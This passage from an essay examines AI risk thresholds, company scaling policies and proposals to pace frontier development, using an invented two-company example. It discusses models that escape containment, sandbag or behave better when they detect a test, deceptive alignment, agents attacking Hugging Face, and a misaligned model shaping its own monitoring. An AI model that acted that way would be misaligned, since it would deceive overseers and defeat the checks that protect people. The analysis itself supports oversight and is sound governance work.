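Critics say that ALARP is vague, stifles innovation and can lead to harmful risk aversion. It is vague, because it doesn't define "grossly". But it gives A a reason to cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.005% if A can do so cheaply, which a single limit does not.

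### Using a risk limit to choose capability thresholds

A company can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. Direct use is more common in other industries. The company estimates the risk of a decision and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again. Exceeding the threshold could rule the decision out, or it could only require the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto.

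Using a risk threshold indirectly starts before the scaling decision. The company chooses the threshold and then builds risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an ability could lead to harm. It uses these to work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of ability becomes a capability threshold. For example, A's limit of 1 in 10,000 might become a rule that no model able to do AI research unaided may run inside the company without a specified set of controls. When the decision comes, staff test for the ability and check the controls without having to estimate a new probability.

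Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help choose them. Their main reason is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. Tests of capabilities are much less uncertain. But capability thresholds chosen without a risk threshold can be arbitrary. For example, a company might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so.

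The indirect method still depends on the unreliable estimate. If A's team is wrong by a factor of ten about how risk depends on ability, its capability threshold will be wrong too, and every later test will carry the same error. The method still seems worthwhile because A's staff make the estimate when no launch is waiting, and outsiders can check test results more easily than a probability.

A harder problem is that Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the ability is very beneficial or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. A's directors could make both arguments as soon as they heard the 1% estimate. This flexibility is sensible for recoverable harms, but for a permanent loss of control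 it defeats most of the limit's purpose.

### From a tolerance to something a company can measure

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability with a severity over a fixed period. Where severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. One example is "no more than a 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

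They treat the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants a model to be better at coding would use more of its budget on the risk of cyberattacks and have less left for other dangers. A budget also covers the combined risk of many models, which a limit on each model does not. A hundred independent models that each just met A's limit would have a combined risk of about 1%.

The next step is risk modelling, which Campos and colleagues take from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries draw event trees, which follow the possible consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. An AI developer would divide each path to harm into steps and ask experts to estimate the probability of each one.

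Finally, the developer turns the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measure of danger, usually a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work. The developer pairs them so that if a model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must meet a certain standard. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a particular level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Once the tolerance and the score are fixed, the developer uses the risk model to work out the minimum standard for the safeguards.

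A could apply this to the earlier variation, in which a new test lowers the chance of running a flawed model to 2% and a flawed model has a 20% chance of escaping control. To get the total risk down to 0.01%, A would also have to cut that 20% to 0.5%. The risk indicator would be the level of ability at which a flawed model could plausibly escape. The control indicator would be the proportion of flawed models that A's containment can hold, which would have to be 99.5%.

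Showing that A meets this standard would be difficult. If a single trial could reproduce a flawed model's entire period of use, A would need about 600 trials in a row without an escape to show with 95% confidence that it meets the standard. No trial can reproduce that whole period, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

If the safeguards can't meet the required standard, Campos and colleagues say development must stop until they can. They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, because strong containment takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. They admit that linking test scores to real-world risk in this way is still difficult. When they wrote, in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance that a dangerously capable language model was safe.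 Because developers have so few safeguards against the worst risks, they say, the main thing a developer can adjust is how capable its models are, which for A means not building the model yet.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The commitment allowed them to define the thresholds by model capabilities or by estimates of risk, and the leading companies chose capabilities.

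OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In it, the company says it won't deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, also covers loss of control, which it divides into three tiers. A model in the second tier does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The company says it estimates the probability of loss of control and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't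 specify the highest probability it would accept.

OpenAI has shown how a capability threshold works in practice. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The threshold led to a quick response without requiring agreement on a probability. But work that met the new requirements continued, and the announcement doesn't include an estimate of the remaining risk.

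The other leading companies took a similar approach in their frameworks of early 2025. Anthropic set thresholds for help with weapons and for autonomous AI research, and committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet the safety standards those thresholds triggered. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels", two of which concerned deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. The first safeguard against this was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Meta based its thresholds on abilities that would let an attacker carry out a particular threat. Collman and colleagues reviewed these three documents, xAI's draft framework and an older one from OpenAI. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, for loss of control or anything else, and none described a process for estimating probabilities. This finding describes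 early 2025, and companies have since replaced several of the documents, but OpenAI's governance framework still has no number for acceptable remaining risk.

The law doesn't set a limit either. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them set its thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. It asks each company to define its own risk tiers and explain when it would accept the remaining risk, but it sets no maximum probability.

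Anthropic used California's figures in a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

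The 50 deaths and the $1 billion are thresholds of severity, which define the harms that count, though many readers took them as the amount of risk that Anthropic would tolerate. To specify how likely such a harm may become before someone has to stop, the bill has only the words "foreseeable and imminent", and these words would decide most cases. A model certain to cause $1.1 billion in damage next week would clearly qualify. A's model, which has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that could kill 8 billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, might not qualify, because a court could find that a 1% danger spread over several years isn't imminent.

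The bill also wouldn't create a limit that no gain can override. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, its users and the public. A could therefore cite its $10 billion loss in court. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

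### The charge of unreasonable confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the review by Collman and colleagues, though the views in it are not MIRI's. Their main complaint is that a company following one of these frameworks lists the dangers it can foresee, guards against those, and in effect treats all other dangers as negligible.

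The clearest example Collman and colleagues give is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. The company wrote that it didn't yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. It also promised to make a compelling case that it had left out no threat carrying a substantial risk. They reply that not understanding the risk from persuasion is no reason to leave it out, and that a good reason would be evidence that the risk is below some stated percentage.

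They also object to how companies use tests. A test shows the minimum a model can do, and the model may be capable of more if users find better ways to prompt it or if it deliberately underperforms. They accuse companies of treating a passed test as proof of safety and of making no allowance for the dangerous abilities that tests miss. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to explain how it reached that estimate and how much risk it is willing to accept. They would accept even a guess, because others could then criticise it. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would halt.

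OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. In its governance framework, it treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did the same with Astra. The complaint about missing numbers still stands, because a company can't show a risk is acceptable without saying how large it is and how much risk it would accept. This is true whether or not the reviewers are right that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster.

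### Objections to a numerical limit

A needs a precise estimate of the risk only if the risk is close to the limit. A limit of 0.01% can look like false precision when A's five safety staff put the risk anywhere from 0.01% to 20%. Aviation engineers can justify a limit of one in a billion because they combine the known failure rates of parts and install backups, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Even so, four of the five estimates are at least ten times A's limit and the fifth is exactly at it, so none of the five staff puts the risk below the limit.

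The objection is stronger when the team is arguing over whether the risk is 0.008% or 0.012% and nobody can tell the difference. Koessler and colleagues would then let other considerations decide. A more cautious company could require a safety margin and treat an uncertain result as a failure, as OpenAI did with Astra's abilities. It would face more delays and false alarms, but a false alarm costs the company money and can be corrected, whereas the harm from a missed danger may be permanent.

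A more worrying objection is that people will lower their estimates to get under the limit. Changing an estimate from 0.011% to 0.009% barely affects an expected-value calculation, but with a limit of 0.01% it determines whether the company may scale the model. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies be required to use more assessors, including outsiders. They also suggest dividing a risk into stages and having different people estimate each one. One group could estimate the chance that A's model has a hidden flaw, and another the chance that a flawed model escapes. Both groups would still know that the company prefers low numbers, but neither could adjust its estimate to bring the total just below the limit.

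Companies can also skew the results of capability tests, so giving up numerical limits wouldn't solve the problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes a capability threshold on these grounds. It reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement, which left the company to certify itself on an ability closely tied to loss of control.

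Any limit involves a judgement about the value of lives, including those of future people, and A's directors have no authority to make that judgement for everyone. Koessler and colleagues agree with Campos and colleagues that regulators should set the limit, as they do in aviation. Until regulators do so, Campos and colleagues want companies to set a tolerance themselves, consult the public, publish the number and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. They reason that a company which goes ahead has already accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf, and that outsiders can't challenge a level they don't know. This is a good argument for publishing a number, but it doesn't make the company's choice legitimate.

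A company that sets its own limit can also raise it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company loosen its requirements if a rival has already released a similar model (Fortune, 2025). A regulator's limit would bind Company B as well as A, and B is even further from meeting it, with a risk 200 times the limit if it doesn't wait and 80 times if it does. If only A obeys, A will spend more than two and a half years getting its risk down to 0.01%, while B goes ahead in four months with a risk of 2%.

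## Counting only the risk a company adds to its rivals'

Some people think the total risk from all developers is what matters to the world. Because B's model is coming anyway, they say A should judge its decision by how it would change that total, not by A's own 1% risk.

Anthropic makes this argument in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field, so the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

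The argument claims that B's risk exists whatever A does, and that A makes its rivals safer by staying at the frontier. The first claim alone gives A little reason to go ahead, because if the risks are independent, A still adds 0.98 percentage points to the total, almost its full 1%. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second claim. In the example, A would have to cut B's risk from 2% to about 1% to offset its own.

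In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how a company might get its rivals to adopt responsible practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When people turn down another company and join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell that company why. He says that after a few such messages, the other company almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

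Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. An honest estimate of A's marginal risk would have to include that acceleration. He also says that a company that is behind can still pull others upwards, though less powerfully. So A would keep some influence over B even if it arrived two months later.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

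Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards the company needed before training or releasing models above certain levels of capability. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

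The promise always had an exception for rivals, which Williams and Freund trace through the early versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

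Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. For example, it will keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

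Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

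### The rules in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have replaced it since. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower" in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is looser than the definition of marginal risk used so far, because A can truthfully say that its 1% is low relative to B's 2% and still add 0.98 percentage points to the total. The word "unavoidably" is also awkward given Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, which is that it can make other companies' systems safer.

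Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must also cover:

- what it knows about how its models and safeguards, current and future, compare with its competitors'
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
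- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models in use or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Its board and an independent trust must approve the report if the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision.

Appendix A of the policy contains three further commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

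| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
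| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If A had adopted these rules and its new model was highly capable, it wouldn't have to delay. B is only four months behind, so A can't say that no competitor will soon have such a model. B's risk is 2%, so A can't say that its competitors have the danger under control. If B had one better safeguard, A could work on matching it while scaling. Under these rules, a company has to wait if it is far ahead or if all its close rivals are careful, but not if a careless rival is close, which is the case people worry about most.

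The commitment for a company in the lead would help if the company had more time. Suppose A had an 18-month lead and regarded anything above six months as significant, so that it could spend up to a year on safety. If every six months of that work cut the risk by 60%, A's risk would fall from 1% to 0.16%. But A could then go ahead even if it still had no strong argument that the risk was contained, because the commitment requires it to delay only while its lead is significant.

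The appendix doesn't prevent Anthropic from being more cautious than this. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, though that doesn't commit it to pausing in any of them. It has nevertheless paused in such a case. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. The six-week delay announced in November came later.

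Appendix A may already apply. Zinner reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic doesn't think that Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, meets the threshold. But the commitment for a company in the lead also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the announcement could satisfy the first half of the condition. The second half looks much harder to meet, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no one else, including OpenAI and Google, will soon build such a model. The company says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

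### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped invent policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, Karnofsky (2026) says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create more agreement about the risks. He concedes that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause, and takes significant responsibility for the change.

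METR's original proposal also had an escape clause that let a company keep scaling if others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else. The company had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this clause assumed a clear moment of danger that may never come.

Karnofsky's evidence is Anthropic's experience with biological weapons. In May 2025 the company adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time. He argues that a company that paused in the middle of it would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise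 money and hire people. He also thinks that a company with a good chance of winning a race is more believable when it calls for everyone to stop.

That is a good argument against pausing mainly to raise the alarm, but a weaker one against pausing to make a model safer. A's six months of work would reduce the risk from its own model to 0.4% even if the pause persuaded no one outside the company.

Karnofsky's other main argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions, but he expects it to assess risks more honestly now that a bad result doesn't automatically lead to a pause.

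He is probably right about the pressure, and it is a problem for anyone who wants companies to enforce limits on themselves. But a company could address it without removing the pause, by having somebody outside decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The new policy also creates a similar pressure. Anthropic now has to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, so it has a reason to conclude that it doesn't have a clear lead.

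Williams and Freund give a more mixed assessment, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published as their view rather than its own. They disliked the change at first but came round to it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

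### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

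Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The company wrote that some safeguards do much less good for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own use of them may depend on whether others use them. It set no test for when others had done too little.

The important difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix is the evidence each requires. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has evidence that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. This difference could decide what A does, because B hasn't built its model yet. A couldn't use OpenAI's clause to relax its safeguards, but it wouldn't have to wait under Anthropic's appendix either.

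OpenAI's conditions still leave the least careful developer with a lot of influence. If that developer lowers its standards, every other company with such a clause may lower its own, as long as it stays somewhat safer than that developer.

### If every company reasons this way

Suppose five companies release models that could each help the same terrorist group, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% as long as at least one of the models is available. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing while the others remain available, so none of them withdraws. The five marginal risks add up to zero even though the total risk is 5%.

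Loss of control is different, because one model's escape doesn't depend on whether another is available. If five companies each run a model with an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 4.9%, and any one of them could lower it by almost a percentage point by stopping. It is therefore much more plausible that a company's own contribution is negligible for misuse than for loss of control, and a company that makes this argument should have to say which danger it means.

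Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, Anthropic wouldn't get those companies to stop by promising to stop itself. He therefore rejects the description of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

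But this doesn't justify the most careful companies in counting only the risk they add to one another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said that some of their safeguards may depend on what others do. If each waits for the others, all three could end up with weaker safeguards than they would choose together, even if none of them could persuade a fourth company to join them.

Events in 2026 also count somewhat against the assumption that a careful company always stops alone. When Anthropic disclosed its pause in training in September, Nolan noted that it was the second of the leading companies to do so after the July incidents. OpenAI was the first. Two rivals can therefore slow down within weeks of each other without a treaty. But both paused only briefly and had their own accidents to respond to, so this doesn't show that one company's restraint causes another's.

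A short delay may also hurt a company less than it fears. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might react very differently to a pause of several years, but they evidently didn't expect Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier over six weeks.

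### Judging rivals on poor information

Companies know little about one another, as Anthropic's figures show. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR, which had access to a private version, used the figures there to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, and concluded that the public version understated it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it hadn't.

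A competitor who read only the public report would have had trouble telling how close Anthropic was. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is sensible, and its competitors presumably keep secrets for the same reason. But under Appendix A, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about those competitors. When companies hide their progress and safeguards from one another, they will usually lack such evidence, and each may carry on.

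Karnofsky acknowledges that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even what their models can do, especially models still in training or used only internally. He still opposes a rule that would make Anthropic pause whenever it lacked evidence that others were careful, because it could force the company to take a very costly step that nobody thought was a good idea. He sees Appendix A mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and expects it to do little good or harm as written.

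Missing information is more worrying when the company stands to gain from a particular answer. A earns $10 billion by not waiting, so its directors will readily believe that B is close behind and careless. B's directors can believe the same about A. Each company could sincerely believe it is the careful developer that must stay ahead, but B would be wrong by the numbers in the example.

### Admitting that the risk is high

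Defenders of the new policy can reply that Anthropic must still estimate, in every risk report, the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Karnofsky adds that dropping the implied promise to pause correctly signals to regulators that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation.

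Admitting a high risk is better than continuing quietly, but Williams and Freund doubt that it would have the same effect as a pause. They argue that Anthropic would attract less attention by calling the risk unacceptable in a report and releasing the model anyway than a company would by stopping sales of its best product. They also note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

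Nobody knows yet how candid Anthropic would be if it believed its models posed a high risk of catastrophe. The company judged the catastrophic risks from its July models to be low, and METR agreed, so it had no high risk to disclose.

The policy also has a gap in the grey zone, the period that Karnofsky expects to last longest, when Anthropic can't show that the risk across the industry is high or that it is low. Anthropic has to provide the four extra analyses only if it determines that this risk "is high", so it doesn't have to provide them in the grey zone. A's directors could use the same gap. Their staff's estimates run from 0.01% to 20%, and the policy contains no number that defines "high", so they could call the risk uncertain and say nothing about B. Requiring the extra analyses whenever a company can't show that the risk is low would close this gap. The requirement would probably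 apply much of the time, but the company would have to do some research and accept some embarrassment rather than pause.

Williams and Freund also argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, a company that believes no company can reasonably stop alone should push hard for rules that apply to everyone. In early 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less than its argument required. Anthropic has since gone further. In June it argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Amodei's November essay proposes legislation to limit the speed of AI development across the industry.

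## Slowing or stopping all frontier developers together

If all frontier developers wait together, they lose few customers to one another, and none can cite a careless rival as a reason to hurry. In the invented example, a joint wait would cut the total risk from 2.98% to about 1.2%. The difficulty is getting both A and B to wait and letting each see that the other is waiting.

Most current proposals are for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would involve, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't endorse and supporters promise benefits that may never come. Dario Amodei has since made one of the more specific proposals, which would slow down his own company as well as others.

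### Why Amodei changed his mind

When an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn a lot from them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment.

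Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI had started to speed up its own development by doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

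A good test of a proposed slowdown is to ask what anyone would do with the extra time. But the same test can justify postponing a slowdown forever, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Amodei has to answer that the models are now dangerous enough to make learning from them urgent, and the July attack is decent evidence for that.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

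- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
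- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei says it has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps remain mostly proposals, although he welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

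Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, disagreed. Amodei also links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter by employees of frontier companies, so the idea has support beyond chief executives.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would therefore benefit Anthropic, whatever its motives.

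### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation covering only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles, most of which no law yet imposes:

| Principle | What the law would require | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | California and the EU require parts of this |
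| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training | Voluntary audits |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Anthropic's voluntary arrangement |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one | Anthropic's voluntary 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Companies' own frameworks, which they can change |

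If the law required a risk assessment only before release, A could train its model and use it internally for months without assessing the risk. Under Amodei's principle, A would have to assess the risk before training began and again before its own staff used the model. A could meet this requirement by reporting a risk of 1% and then continue, unless the testers used their power to block training. That power goes much further than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have required the government to persuade a court that the danger was imminent.

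Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, a company trains a model, the model helps researchers find better training methods, and the company uses those methods to train a stronger model sooner. The speed limit adds a wait to each round of this loop. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from growing out of control.

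Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, but the company may use the model for safety and security work during that time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the company's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. He has also said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

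Exempting safety work from the speed limit is sensible, since that work is the purpose of the wait. But the exemption would let a misaligned model help, from the first day, to write the software that monitors it, and the model could do a lot of harm that way.

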